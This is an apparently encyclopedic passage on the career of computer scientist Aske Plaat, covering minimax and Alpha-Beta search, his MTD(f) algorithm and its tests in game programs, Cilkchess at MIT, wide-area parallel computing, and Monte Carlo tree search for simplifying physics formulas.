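# The career of Aske Plaat, from game-tree search to Leiden University

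## Who Aske Plaat is, and how computers search a game

Aske Plaat is a Dutch computer scientist and professor of data science at Leiden University. Programmers of chess and other board games know him for MTD(f), a search algorithm from his doctoral research. Leiden University's page *Aske Plaat* lists reinforcement learning, combinatorial reasoning, games and self-learning systems among his current interests. The methods of his field changed more than once while he worked in it. In the preface to *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that game researchers since the 1950s, himself included, grew up with one way of searching a game, and that new algorithms in 2006 and 2013 each upset their assumptions.

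### The game tree and its value

A program that plays chess or checkers chooses a move by looking ahead. It tries each of its moves, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. The positions it can reach form a game tree, with positions as nodes and moves as branches. The current position is the root, and the positions where the search stops are the leaves. A move by one player is called a ply, and programmers measure the depth of a search in plies.

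In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number can express how good an outcome is for both. By convention, Max is the player who wants a high number and Min is the player who wants a low one.

In a game tree two plies deep, Max moves first and can play A or B. After A, Min can choose between outcomes worth 9 and 6. After B, Min can choose between 3 and 5. Min will choose 6 after A and 3 after B, so A is worth 6, B is worth 3, and Max plays A. The root therefore has a minimax value of 6, which is the value of the position when one player always picks the highest outcome and the other always picks the lowest.

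In tic-tac-toe a computer can follow every line to the end of the game, where each leaf is a win, draw or loss. Chess is far too large for that, so a chess program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is from features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. The minimax calculation is the same, but it uses these estimates at the leaves instead of actual results.

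Deeper searches generally lead to better moves, so search speed matters. If every position offers *w* moves, a search to depth *d* has *w<sup>d</sup>* leaves. For chess, *w* is about 35. In his thesis *Research Re: Search & Re-search*, Plaat (1996) considered a machine that evaluates a million positions a second, fast for the time, and has to play 40 moves in two hours. It has time for about 180 million evaluations per move. A five-ply search takes about 53 million and a six-ply search about 1.8 billion, so plain minimax could finish a five-ply search but not a six-ply one. Grandmaster-level play requires a significantly deeper search.

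### Alpha-Beta

Much of that work is unnecessary, as the small tree shows. Suppose the program has found that A is worth 6. It then looks at the first reply to B, which leads to 3. Min can now hold Max to 3 or less after B. Max can get 6 from A, so B is worse whatever the last outcome is. The program can skip the 5 and still get the correct value of 6.

The Alpha-Beta algorithm keeps track of two numbers as it searches a game tree. Alpha is the value Max can already count on, and beta is the value Min can already hold Max to. Together they form the search window. Once a position's value can no longer fall inside the window, the algorithm skips the remaining moves there, which programmers call a cutoff. Several people seem to have come up with the idea independently in the late 1950s.

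How much Alpha-Beta saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program looks at B first, it finds 3 and 5, then 9 and 6, and nothing has dropped out. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 how much there is to gain when the best move always comes first. Any algorithm that is to prove the minimax value of a uniform tree must then examine at least

$$w^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} + w^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} - 1$$

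leaves, where the brackets round *d*/2 down and up. For the example, with two moves per position and a depth of two, this comes to three leaves, exactly the number that Alpha-Beta examined with A in front. For a tree with ten moves per position and a depth of six it comes to 1,999 leaves out of a million. In the best case a program can search about twice as deep as plain minimax in the same time. In the worst case it gains nothing.

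Alpha-Beta is a depth-first search. It follows each line of play to its end before starting the next, working from left to right. It needs hardly any memory because it only tracks the current line.

### Windows, tables and repeated searches

Programmers spent three decades bringing Alpha-Beta closer to its best case, and three of their techniques matter for what Plaat did later.

One way to get more cutoffs is to narrow the search window, so that positions fall outside it sooner. Null-window search, which Judea Pearl introduced under the name Test, narrows the window as far as possible. It sets alpha and beta to neighbouring whole numbers, so that no value fits between them. A single search can then no longer return the exact value, only whether it lies above or below one number.

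On the example tree, a program might test whether the root is worth at least 6. It looks at both replies to A, finds 9 and 6, and can answer yes after two leaves, without looking at B. It might also test whether the root is worth at least 7. The 6 under A and the 3 under B show that neither move can reach 7, so the answer is no, after three leaves. Together, the two answers show that the root's value is exactly 6.

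NegaScout is a variant of Alpha-Beta that grew out of Alexander Reinefeld's work and is closely related to Principal Variation Search (PVS). It relies on the fact that most positions need only such a yes-or-no answer. It searches the first move with a wide window, assuming that this move is the best, and then uses null windows to check that the others are no better. If one of them is better, NegaScout searches that move again with a wider window. Most strong game programs of the mid-1990s used NegaScout.

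Repeated searches examine some of the same positions, as the two tests above did with the 9 and the 6. A transposition table reduces this repeated work by storing the results for positions already searched. It was originally meant to handle what chess players call transpositions, where different orders of moves lead to the same position. These are common, and without a table the program would search the position again each time. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 5,478 legal positions, but up to 362,880 sequences of moves lead through them. For each position, the table typically stores a value or a bound on it, the depth of the search that produced it, and the best move found.

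That last item is useful with iterative deepening, in which a program searches to depth 1, then starts again and searches to depth 2, and so on until its time is up. The tree grows so fast with depth that the earlier rounds usually take very little time compared with the last one, and the program always has a move ready when the clock runs out. More importantly, the best move from the previous round is usually a good guess for the next. The program takes it from the table and tries it first, which gives Alpha-Beta the ordering it needs. Plaat writes in the textbook that in strong programs the first move tried is the best one in more than 90 per cent of positions.

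### SSS* and what people thought of it

Best-first search always extends the line that currently looks most promising, rather than following a fixed order. It had done well in problems with a single decision maker, with the A* algorithm as the familiar example, so one would expect it to do well in games too.

The main candidate was SSS*, which George Stockman published in 1979. Stockman was analysing electrocardiograms, not games, and wanted to consider several readings of a waveform at once, always extending the best one so far. Applied to a game, SSS* keeps a list of positions, sorted by the highest value each could still have.

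On the example tree, SSS* starts by examining one reply to each move and finds 9 after A and 3 after B. Because Min chooses the reply, further replies can only lower these values, so A is worth at most 9 and B at most 3. A has the higher limit, so SSS* continues there. It finds the 6 and stops, because A is now worth exactly 6 and B cannot reach that. SSS* has examined three outcomes, as many as Alpha-Beta did. If B comes first in the tree, however, Alpha-Beta has to examine all four outcomes, while SSS* still needs only three.

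Stockman proved that SSS* never evaluates more leaves than Alpha-Beta. Simulations repeatedly showed that it evaluated considerably fewer on average. The algorithm drew a good deal of academic attention and featured prominently in six further articles in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Yet in the early 1990s all the strong game programs used depth-first search.

Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1995), in *A Minimax Algorithm Better than Alpha-Beta?*, explained why programmers avoided SSS*. Its core is a table of six interlocking rules for adding positions to the list and removing them, and it is hard to see from these rules what the algorithm is doing or how it relates to Alpha-Beta. SSS* also seemed to need far too much memory. The list grows roughly as *w*<sup>*d*/2</sup>, which would mean some 53 million entries for a ten-ply chess search, while basic Alpha-Beta has to store only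 a single line of moves. The program must also keep the list sorted, which could take more time than the search saved.

So the accepted view was that SSS* was better in principle but unusable in practice. Both claims rested on rather thin evidence. The proof concerned the basic algorithms, and the simulations mostly used artificial trees, often without the transposition tables that every serious program had. Plaat found no published measurement of SSS* in a high-performance game program, so nobody knew how it would compare with the version of Alpha-Beta that people used. The closest was a 1987 study by Oliver Vornberger and Burkhard Monien, which used real chess positions, but their program at that time had no transposition table, null windows or iterative deepening.

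### Sampling, learning and language models

Minimax with Alpha-Beta worked well for chess, checkers and Othello, and poorly for Go. A Go position offers around 200 moves where a chess position offers 35, and nobody had found a fast and reliable evaluation function for it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, avoids both problems by sampling. It grows a tree one position at a time, in rounds of four steps:

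1. Starting from the root, it selects one move after another until it reaches the edge of the tree built so far.
2. It adds a new position there.
3. From that position it plays the game to the end, in the simplest version with random moves.
4. It passes the result back up the line and updates the number of visits and wins for each position on the way.

The selection in the first step decides where the effort goes. A common rule, UCT, picks the move *j* with the highest value of

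$$\frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the number of wins after that move, *n<sub>j</sub>* the number of times the search has tried it, and *n* the number of visits to the position above it. The first term favours moves that have done well, and programmers speak of exploitation. The second favours moves that the search has hardly tried, which is exploration. The constant *C* sets the balance. To someone brought up on minimax this was strange, since the whole point had been to try every move in case a harmless-looking one concealed an attack. MCTS leaves moves out on purpose and takes averages where minimax takes the highest or lowest value.

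The same balance is central to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty rather than being shown the right action, and adjusts its estimate of how good that action was in that situation. A table can hold these estimates for a small problem, but a large one needs a neural network, so that experience with one situation carries over to similar ones. Using a neural network this way is called deep reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined it with MCTS.

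A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. By doing this repeatedly, it can write, answer questions and produce computer code, but on its own it only produces output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook Plaat co-wrote, describes an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. It describes an agentic large language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, runs the tools it selects, such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. This lets the system reason in steps and interact with its surroundings or with other agents.

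## Doctoral research in Rotterdam and Edmonton, 1993 to 1996

Plaat began his doctoral research in May 1993 at Erasmus University Rotterdam, with the computer scientists Arie de Bruin and Wim Pijls. The two had studied SSS* for some years and found a simpler way to describe what it does. From October 1994 to October 1995 Plaat spent most of his time at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, working with Jonathan Schaeffer, whose checkers program Chinook was world champion by the time Plaat finished. Plaat defended his thesis, *Research Re: Search & Re-search* (1996), in Rotterdam on 20 June 1996.

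Plaat obtained his PhD from Erasmus University Rotterdam, according to the title page of his thesis, the document closest to the event. Leiden University's staff page lists the University of Alberta instead. The mix-up is understandable, since Schaeffer and de Bruin were his two main supervisors and Plaat did much of the experimental work with Schaeffer in Edmonton.

### SSS* as a series of Alpha-Beta searches

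De Bruin and Pijls explained SSS* in terms of solution trees, the parts of a game tree that prove a bound on the root's value. To prove that Max can get at most a certain value, a program must examine every move by Max but only one good reply to each. To prove that Max can get at least a certain value, it must examine one good move by Max and every reply.

In the example tree, A leads to 9 or 6 and B to 3 or 5. The 6 and the 3 prove that the root is worth at most 6, and the 9 and the 6 prove that it is worth at least 6. Both proofs use the 6, so three outcomes are enough to establish the root's value. In a uniform tree, the upper bound takes *w*<sup>⌈*d*/2⌉</sup> leaves and the lower bound takes *w*<sup>⌊*d*/2⌋</sup>. The two share one leaf, so the total is Knuth and Moore's minimum.

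SSS* works only with upper bounds and refines its solution tree until the bound can go no lower. In spring 1994 the Rotterdam group found that null-window searches build the same trees. Whenever such a search shows that the root is worth less than the number tested, it has built a solution tree for an upper bound.

Two additions make this method practical. The search returns a bound instead of a yes or no, so a test for 9 may show that the root is worth at most 6. A transposition table carries the bounds from one search to the next. Plaat called the procedure Memory-enhanced Test, or MT, after Pearl's Test.

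SSS* now becomes a short loop. The program tests for infinity, takes the upper bound that comes back, tests for that number, and goes on until the answer is yes. On the example tree this takes three passes:

1. The program tests whether the root is worth infinity. One reply to each move is enough for a no. It finds 9 after A and 3 after B, so the upper bound is 9.
2. It tests for 9. The table already limits B to 3, so the program returns to A, tries the second reply and finds the 6. The upper bound drops to 6.
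3. It tests for 6. The table holds both replies to A, and neither is below 6. The answer is yes, so 6 is also a lower bound and the search is over.

The program has examined the 9, the 3 and the 6 in the same order as SSS*, but without keeping a sorted list. Pijls did most of the work on the proof that this holds in general. He also suggested a simpler demonstration, which inserts the list operations of SSS* into the Alpha-Beta code and matches them with Stockman's six rules. Plaat and colleagues summed up the result as "SSS\* = α-β + TT", where TT is the transposition table.

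The remaining objection to SSS* was its memory use. In early October 1994, over lunch in a Korean restaurant on the Edmonton campus, Plaat and Schaeffer estimated how much space a solution tree for chess would take. The amount seemed reasonable, which contradicted every paper they knew. They ran experiments to find their mistake, but the estimate held up. At the depths they tested, SSS* needed about 131,000 table entries, or roughly 2 megabytes. It needed so little because storing leaves brings little benefit and null windows cut off many branches. Alpha-Beta needed about as much memory to run well, because it relies on the table for good move ordering.

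### The MTD(f) loop

Nothing in the loop requires it to start from infinity. DUAL*, the mirror image of SSS*, starts from minus infinity and works upwards. Another option is to start in the middle and keep halving the interval. Plaat and his colleagues got the best results by starting close to where the answer was likely to be. A program that uses iterative deepening already has a good estimate, namely the value from the previous round. They called this version MTD(f), with MTD for "MT driver" and *f* for the first guess:

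```
function MTD(root, f)
    g := f
    upper := +infinity
    lower := -infinity
    repeat
        if g = lower then test := g + 1 else test := g
        g := AlphaBeta(root, test - 1, test)
        if g < test then upper := g else lower := g
    until lower = upper
    return g
```

The fourth line from the end is an ordinary null-window search with a transposition table. If it returns a value below the number tested, that value is an upper bound. Otherwise it is a lower bound, and the next test is for one point more. From a first guess of 6, the example tree needs two passes:

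| First guess | Test | Result | Outcomes newly examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | At least 6? | Yes, lower bound 6 | 9 and 6 |
| | At least 7? | No, upper bound 6 | 3 |
| Infinity (SSS*) | At least infinity? | No, upper bound 9 | 9 and 3 |
| | At least 9? | No, upper bound 6 | 6 |
| | At least 6? | Yes, lower bound 6 | None |

Both runs examine the same three outcomes, so the better start saves only one pass. It saves far more in a real program, where scores can range over thousands of points. SSS* usually needs hundreds of passes there, and each one must go down through the stored tree again.

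The four researchers first described MTD(f) in a University of Alberta technical report of December 1994. The report won the International Computer Chess Association's Novag award for the best computer chess publication of 1994/1995.

### Tests in three game programs

The new algorithms called Alpha-Beta repeatedly in a loop, so Plaat and Schaeffer could test them in existing tournament programs with few changes. They used the Othello program Keyano, Schaeffer's chess program Phoenix, and Chinook. They chose 20 test positions, mostly from sequences of moves in tournament games, because standard test sets tend to contain positions picked for a special feature, such as a tactical trick.

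All the algorithms used the same move ordering and the same transposition table, which had room for about two million entries. According to Plaat, nobody had compared depth-first and best-first game search with equal memory before. The baseline was Aspiration NegaScout, which is NegaScout with its first window narrowed around the expected value.

| Program | Game | Average moves per position | Search depth in plies | Time saved by MTD(f) |
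|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | Checkers | 3 | 15 to 17 | About 5% |
| Keyano | Othello | 10 | 9 to 10 | About 5% |
| Phoenix | Chess | 36 | 7 to 8 | 9 to 16% |

MTD(f) evaluated 5 to 10 per cent fewer leaf positions than Aspiration NegaScout, depending on the game, and visited fewer positions overall. It needed only 3 to 6 passes on average per round of iterative deepening, where the minimum is two. The execution times are less certain, because they come from typical runs on a Sun SPARC workstation and Plaat got different timings on other machines. *Best-First and Depth-First Minimax Search in Practice* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2015) gave a slightly lower figure for Phoenix, 9 to 13 per cent.

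SSS* performed worse than its reputation suggested. It examined only a few per cent fewer leaves than Alpha-Beta in chess and Othello, and at some depths in checkers it examined more. Stockman had proved that SSS* never examines more leaves than Alpha-Beta, but his proof assumes that a program always tries the moves in a position in the same order. Iterative deepening changes the order from round to round. If Alpha-Beta searches more positions in one round, it also stores more good moves, which can save it work in the next. NegaScout generally beat SSS*, and the difference was clear when the count included interior positions as well as leaves. Although the practical objections to SSS* no longer applied, there was no longer a reason to use it. Plaat concluded that it should become "a footnote in the history of game-tree search".

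Earlier simulations had produced very different results. In one, SSS* built trees about half the size of Alpha-Beta's. Plaat attributed the difference to the simulations' artificial trees. In a real game, the number of moves varies, a position's score resembles that of the position before it, a move good in one position is often good in another, and different lines can lead to the same position. Game programs exploit all these features, but the simulations he knew of included at most one. His own group had also run simulations, and he wrote that the group was "quite shocked" at how easy it was to draw wrong conclusions from them.

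To have every algorithm search the same tree, Plaat and Schaeffer switched off search extensions, which look deeper into critical lines, and forward pruning, which drops unpromising moves without proof. Tournament programs normally used both, so the tests were also partly artificial. Plaat expected the two techniques to affect MTD(f) much as they affected NegaScout, but he left this for others to test.

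### The minimal graph and Enhanced Transposition Cutoff

Plaat and Schaeffer were disappointed that MTD(f) gained only a few percentage points. They suspected that their programs were already close to the theoretical minimum, leaving little for any algorithm to gain. Other researchers' figures supported this. The chess program Hitech, for instance, searched about 1.5 times the minimum, and Zugzwang 1.2 times.

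In practice, programmers took the minimum to be the tree that Alpha-Beta would search if the first move it tried always produced the cutoff. But another move might produce the same cutoff with less work. In chess, a series of checks leaves the opponent few replies, which keeps the tree small, while a quiet move may reach the same result through a much larger tree. Lines can also reach positions that the program has already searched, which makes the tree a graph and further reduces the work.

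Nobody can calculate the true minimal graph for a search of useful depth. The number of positions a program must search to get one cutoff may depend on what it has searched elsewhere, so finding the best combination of cutoffs would mean trying all of them. Plaat and Schaeffer still found smaller graphs than the accepted minimum, by searching all the moves in the last two or three plies for the cutoff that needed the fewest positions, or by looking for more opportunities to reuse earlier results. The accepted minimum was too large by a factor of at least 1.25 in chess, about 1.5 in Othello and about 2 in checkers. Programs therefore had more room for improvement than their programmers thought.

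This way of finding the cutoffs that need the least search takes too long during a game, but one of the ideas was fast enough. In Enhanced Transposition Cutoff, the program checks the transposition table for the position after each possible move before it searches any of them. Suppose Max needs at least 6 for a cutoff, and the move the program would normally try first leads to a position it has not searched. If the table shows that another move leads to a position worth 7, the program can stop without searching further.

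The technique made search trees 20 to 30 per cent smaller in chess and checkers. In Othello, where one move can change many squares and different lines seldom lead to the same position, the reduction was about 4 per cent. The extra lookups take time, so the program performs best when it skips them in the last two plies. Schaeffer had suggested the method early on "just to try as a first cut". None of the several more elaborate ideas tried later gave a consistent improvement.

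### MTD(f) since 1996

Chess programs do not bear out the common claim that MTD(f) largely replaced NegaScout in programs for chess, checkers and Othello. Stockfish, for years the leading open-source chess program, uses Principal Variation Search, a close relative of NegaScout. MTD(f) did find users, including the MIT chess program Cilkchess and several draughts programs. The Chess Programming Wiki's page *MTD(f)* lists a July 1999 forum post by Don Dailey, one of the Cilkchess programmers, titled "MTD is a big win". Later threads on the list include "What am I missing with respect to MTDf" from 2018 and "MTDF - what am I doing wrong?" from 2020.

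One difficulty is that the search depends on a good first guess. When Plaat started it at different distances from the true value, the tree was generally smallest close to that value, and the guess had to be quite close to make a real difference. A program whose score jumps from one round to the next therefore loses much of the advantage. If the score swings between odd and even depths, the value from two rounds earlier is a better guess. A wider range of scores can also mean more passes. Keyano's scores ran from −64 to 64, and it rarely needed more than three passes. Chinook's ran from −9,000 to 9,000, and some positions took 12 to 20.

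Search inconsistencies are another problem. A transposition table can mix results from searches of different depths, so two passes may contradict each other. Plaat listed this as an unsolved problem for game programs in general, and one that sometimes made programs lose games. MTD(f) is particularly vulnerable because it chooses its move from a series of yes-or-no tests. A yes comes with a move good enough to reach the number tested, but a no gives only upper bounds, which do not show that any move is good. If the last pass ends in a no and the passes contradict each other, the table may list a bad move as the best one.

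In *MTD(f) Experiments* (2018), the Dutch draughts programmer Jan-Jaap van Horssen fixes this by changing the chosen move only after a test returns yes. In the example, the program would choose A after the test for 6 and keep it regardless of which move was in the table after the test for 7. His loop also stops as soon as the lower bound is no longer below the upper one, whereas the original stops only when the two are equal. In *Move selection in MTD(f)* (2019), Van Horssen adds that Ed Gilbert and Gérard Taille, who wrote the draughts programs Kingsrow and Damy, had independently found equivalent solutions but not published them.

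Van Horssen's own program, Max, needed about five passes on average. However, MTD(f) cannot supply the full line of best play that Alpha-Beta provides, and it was slightly worse at predicting the opponent's reply, which a program must do to think during the opponent's turn. In games of Max against itself, MTD(f) predicted the reply correctly about 96 per cent as often as Alpha-Beta did.

Cohen-Solal (2025) ran a much broader test in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, comparing search algorithms on 22 games with about fifty evaluation functions per game, learned by reinforcement learning. Every algorithm played against Unbounded Minimax, a best-first search that, unlike SSS*, has no fixed depth. A score of 100 per cent means winning every game, −100 per cent losing every game, and 0 an even result.

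| Algorithm | Average score at 10 seconds a move | Average score at 1 second a move |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded Minimax | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| MTD(f) | −39.7% | −44.4% |
| Alpha-Beta | −41.8% | −46.5% |
| PVS | −42.3% | −42.1% |

MTD(f) performed slightly better than the other Alpha-Beta algorithms at ten seconds a move, but worse than PVS at one second. As in Plaat's tests thirty years earlier, the Alpha-Beta algorithms performed similarly, but all of them were now far behind Unbounded Minimax except in the three draughts variants. MTD(f) beat Unbounded Minimax in each of these at ten seconds a move.

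The evaluation functions came from Cohen-Solal's learning system, Athénan, which normally uses Unbounded Minimax, so they may have suited that algorithm. The result is also weak evidence about a chess program like Stockfish, which combines PVS with many chess-specific techniques. Richard Korf and David Chickering had already proposed Unbounded Minimax in the 1990s, and Plaat mentions in his thesis that it did well on simulated trees of moderate depth but that deeper searches became too lopsided. Cohen-Solal's explanation for its return is that evaluation functions in the 1990s were too weak. A search that follows only the most promising lines depends heavily on accurate scores, and programs can now learn to score positions much better.

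## MIT, Amsterdam, work outside academia and Tilburg, 1996 to 2014

After his doctorate, Plaat became a postdoctoral fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in Charles Leiserson's group at the Laboratory for Computer Science. Later biographies date the post to 1997 or give no date. Documents from the time narrow this to between June 1996, when he defended his thesis, and September 1997, when his first report from Amsterdam appeared. MIT News described him as a postdoctoral fellow on 30 April 1997 in *LCS software checks in at chess tournament* (1997). A fellowship from Erasmus University Rotterdam partly paid for his work at MIT.

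### Cilk and Cilkchess

Leiserson's group was developing Cilk, an extension of the programming language C for computers with several processors. Such a computer is only faster if the program keeps its processors busy, which is difficult in game-tree search because the work does not split into equal parts. One move may produce a cutoff at once while the next needs a long search, and the program cannot predict which will happen. Alpha-Beta also uses the value of the first move to narrow the window for the others. A program that searches several moves at once starts some of them without that value, so it may search positions that a cutoff would have skipped.

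This made chess a demanding test, and it was part of the project from the beginning. Cilk grew out of an earlier system that the group was using to write a chess program. The speaker in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture called chess programs "sort of the raison d'etre for Cilk". The group's program Socrates came third in the 1994 International Computer Chess Championship on a 512-node machine, according to lecture slides by Leiserson and Kuszmaul (2004).

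Cilk adds three keywords to C. The word `cilk` marks a procedure that can run in parallel, `spawn` starts a procedure without waiting for it to finish, and `sync` waits for everything the current procedure has started. Leiserson and Plaat (1998), in *Programming Parallel Applications In Cilk*, used the Fibonacci numbers as an example, where each number is the sum of the two before it:

```
x = spawn fib(n-1);
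y = spawn fib(n-2);
sync;
return x + y;
```

The two calls can run at the same time, and `sync` makes the program wait for both *x* and *y* before adding them. The programmer does not have to assign tasks to processors. Each processor works on its own most recent task and leaves the older ones waiting. In a method called work stealing, a processor that runs out of work picks another at random and takes that processor's oldest waiting task, which in a tree search is usually a large one.

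Two quantities largely determine how long a Cilk program takes. The work, *T*<sub>1</sub>, is the time that one processor would need for everything. The critical path, *T*<sub>∞</sub>, is the time for the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, which extra processors cannot shorten. On *P* processors the running time is roughly

$$T_P \approx \frac{T_1}{P} + T_\infty$$

Leiserson and Plaat tested Cilk on a Sun computer with eight processors. One program solved a puzzle about placing 22 queens on a board so that none attacks another. It had 150 seconds of work and a critical path of 0.0015 seconds, so the formula gives 18.8 seconds, which matched the measured time. A simulation of bodies attracting one another had 124 seconds of work but a critical path of 8.3 seconds. The formula gives 23.8 seconds and the run took 25, so eight processors made it only about five times faster.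 The formula did worse on one matrix calculation, which took 18 seconds instead of the expected 11.5. The formula ignores the time processors spend fetching data from memory.

Cilkchess was the group's next chess program, with Don Dailey as lead programmer and Leiserson leading the project. It combined a parallel version of MTD(f) with forward pruning, which Plaat had left out of his thesis experiments. Cilkchess won the Dutch Open Computer Chess Championship in autumn 1996 and came second in 1997 and 1998, according to the International Computer Games Association's page *Cilkchess*.

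In April 1997 Dailey and Plaat took Cilkchess to the Aegon tournament in the Netherlands, where 50 computer programs met 50 human players. In the first five rounds it won three games, two of them against international masters, and drew two, one of them against the defending champion, grandmaster Yasser Seirawan. A draw in the sixth and last round would have put it first among the computers, but it lost to the international master Johan van Mil after making an early mistake whose consequences lay beyond its search depth. Dailey told MIT News that he had seen it coming and knew the program could not. At that point Cilkchess was examining 2.5 million possibilities a second and looking ten moves ahead. It finished with four points, tied with 16 others for 11th place. The computers as a group beat the humans by 151.5 points to 148.5.

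Plaat was still listed among Cilkchess's authors at the 1999 world championship in Paderborn, after he had left MIT. By then the program ran on 256 processors at NASA's Ames research centre, had a 32-gigabyte transposition table and typically searched more than 15 plies deep in the late middle game. The team had tuned the evaluation function by having the program learn from thousands of games against itself. Cilkchess scored five points from seven games.

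### Wide-area computing with Henri Bal

In 1997 Plaat received a grant from the Dutch research council NWO to work with the computer scientist Henri Bal at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Leiden University also lists a Killam Memorial Postdoctoral Fellowship for that year.

Bal's group wanted to run a single program on several clusters at once. A cluster is a set of computers on a fast local network. Institutions in different cities can pool their clusters, but the links between cities are much slower. Each message takes longer to arrive (higher latency), and often less data gets through per second (lower bandwidth). A program written for one cluster sends messages as if all the machines were equally close, so on a wide-area system it can spend much of its time waiting for messages.

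Leiden University's *Publications* page for Plaat lists a September 1997 report on adapting parallel programs to wide-area clusters. In March 1998 Plaat, Bal and Rutger Hofman followed it with a study of how sensitive such programs are to large differences between fast and slow links. The study became a conference paper in 1999 and a journal article in 2001.

One remedy is to organise the messages in two layers, like the network itself. Suppose 64 computers form four clusters of 16, and one computer has to send the same data to the other 63. If it sends the data to each computer separately, 48 messages cross the slow links between clusters. If it sends one copy to each of the other three clusters, where one computer passes it on to the rest, only three messages cross those links. MagPIe, which Thilo Kielmann, Plaat and others presented in 1999, applied this idea to MPI, a standard set of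 routines for exchanging messages between processors.

Transposition tables are harder to adapt. On a cluster, each machine can hold part of the table, with a fixed rule that assigns every position to one machine. When a processor using work stealing reaches a new position, it has to send a query to the assigned machine to check whether the position has already been searched, and wait for the reply. On 64 machines, about 63 out of 64 queries go to another machine.

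John Romein, Plaat, Bal and Schaeffer proposed a different method in 1999, called transposition-table-driven scheduling. It sends the work to the table entry instead of fetching the entry:

1. A processor that generates a new position sends it to the machine responsible for that position, then carries on with its next task.
2. The receiving machine looks the position up in its own memory. If the table shows that no further search is necessary, it drops the position.
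3. Otherwise it generates the positions one move further on and sends each of them to the machine responsible.

No processor has to wait for a reply, so a slow link delays a piece of work without leaving any processor idle, as long as there is other work to do. A position reached through different orders of moves always goes to the same machine, so two processors don't both search it. The method suits single-player puzzles, where the program searches for a solution. It is harder to combine with Alpha-Beta, which has to send values back up the tree to determine what it can skip.

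### PricewaterhouseCoopers and the Ministry of Justice

Plaat worked at the Vrije Universiteit until 1999, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. He then worked in IT governance at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers before moving to the Dutch Ministry of Justice. IT governance concerns how an organisation makes decisions about its computer systems, such as who approves a project and who is responsible for its cost.

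The evidence for these years is thin. The wiki gives no dates for either post and no job title at the ministry. An author biography from 2014 omits both employers but lists NHTV Breda, a university of applied sciences, also without dates. Plaat's publication list is consistent with a long absence from research. It has nothing between May 2002, when a journal published the longer version of the scheduling work, and June 2010.

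### The chair at Tilburg

In October 2009 Plaat became a professor at Tilburg University. His title, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, was professor of information and complex decision making. He gave his inaugural lecture, *De Vlinder en de Mier* ("The Butterfly and the Ant"), in Dutch on 11 June 2010, with the English subtitle *On modeling behavior in organizations*. In 2012 he co-edited the proceedings of a Tilburg conference on government and information, a subject close to his previous work.

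At Tilburg, Plaat also returned to games. Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist who had written his doctoral thesis on chess and artificial intelligence, had moved there from Maastricht in 2008. The Max Euwe Centrum's *Expanded BioGraphy* names van den Herik as founding director of the Tilburg centre for Cognition and Communication, where Plaat also worked. He and Plaat edited the proceedings of three computer games conferences, held in Kanazawa in 2010, Tilburg in 2011 and Yokohama in 2013. Their joint papers covered subjects including plagiarism in game programming competitions, how players' age relates to their style in the shooting game *Battlefield 3*, and computer-controlled opponents for air combat training.

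### Simplifying formulas with tree search

The Tilburg project with the most detailed results came from particle physics. Jos Vermaseren, a physicist at Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, had written FORM, a program for manipulating very large formulas. Predicting the outcome of a particle collision can produce a formula with hundreds of thousands or millions of terms, which a computer must evaluate repeatedly with different numbers. Removing an operation from the formula saves time at each evaluation.

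Horner's method, a classic technique from 1819, does this by moving variables outside brackets. With several variables the result depends on which one goes first. The formula

$$x^2z + x^3y + x^3yz$$

takes nine multiplications as it stands. Taking out *x* first and then *y* gives

$$x^2(z + x(y(1+z)))$$

with four multiplications. Taking out *y* first gives

$$x^2z + y(x^3(1+z))$$

with six. The program can then look for parts that occur more than once and calculate them only once, much as a transposition table lets a chess program reuse a position. The best order is the one that leaves the fewest operations after both steps.

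Fifteen variables can be put in about 1.3 trillion orders, so a program cannot try them all. The usual rule was to start with the variable that occurs most often. In *Improving multivariate Horner schemes with Monte Carlo tree search* (2012), Kuipers, Vermaseren and colleagues, including Plaat and van den Herik, compared this rule with a million random orders for a physics formula with 15 variables. The rule did better than the average random order, but some random orders were far better. The good orders also ended with the same variables.

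That pattern suggested a tree search. In the group's version of MCTS, the root stands for an empty order and each branch adds a variable. The program follows promising branches, adds one new variable, and fills in the rest at random. It then simplifies the formula using that order and counts the remaining operations. The score, which takes the place of a game result, is the original number of operations divided by the number remaining.

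With 10,000 tries, MCTS left 21 to 39 per cent fewer operations than the usual rule in three physics formulas. With only 300 tries on the largest formula, it did worse than the rule. On a test formula with 14 variables, the usual rule took 0.29 seconds and left 20,210 operations, while MCTS took about 23 minutes and left 13,786. The extra time is worthwhile only if a computer will evaluate the formula very often, as in physics.

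The other difficulty was the exploration constant *C*, which Kuipers and colleagues had to find by trial and error. With 10,000 tries, the values they chose for the three physics formulas differed by a factor of up to 50. *Combining Simulated Annealing and Monte Carlo Tree Search for Expression Simplification* (2013) introduced a variant that explores less as the search goes on, which made *C* easier to choose but did not remove the need to choose it.

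In December 2012 the European Research Council awarded the project, by then called HEPGAME, a five-year Advanced Grant. Vermaseren was the principal investigator, and Plaat co-wrote the proposal. The name combines high energy physics with games, and the plan was to use search techniques from games to solve equations in physics.

### A simpler method

The HEPGAME researchers soon found that MCTS was a poor fit for the problem. A game program searches for its next move and can search again after the opponent replies, but here the order of all the variables counts, as *HEPGAME and the Simplification of Expressions* (2014) points out. With more than about 20 variables, many branches never reached the bottom of the tree, so the last variables stayed in random order. *Code Optimization in FORM* (2013) notes that it could therefore matter a great deal whether the program built the order from the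 front or from the back.

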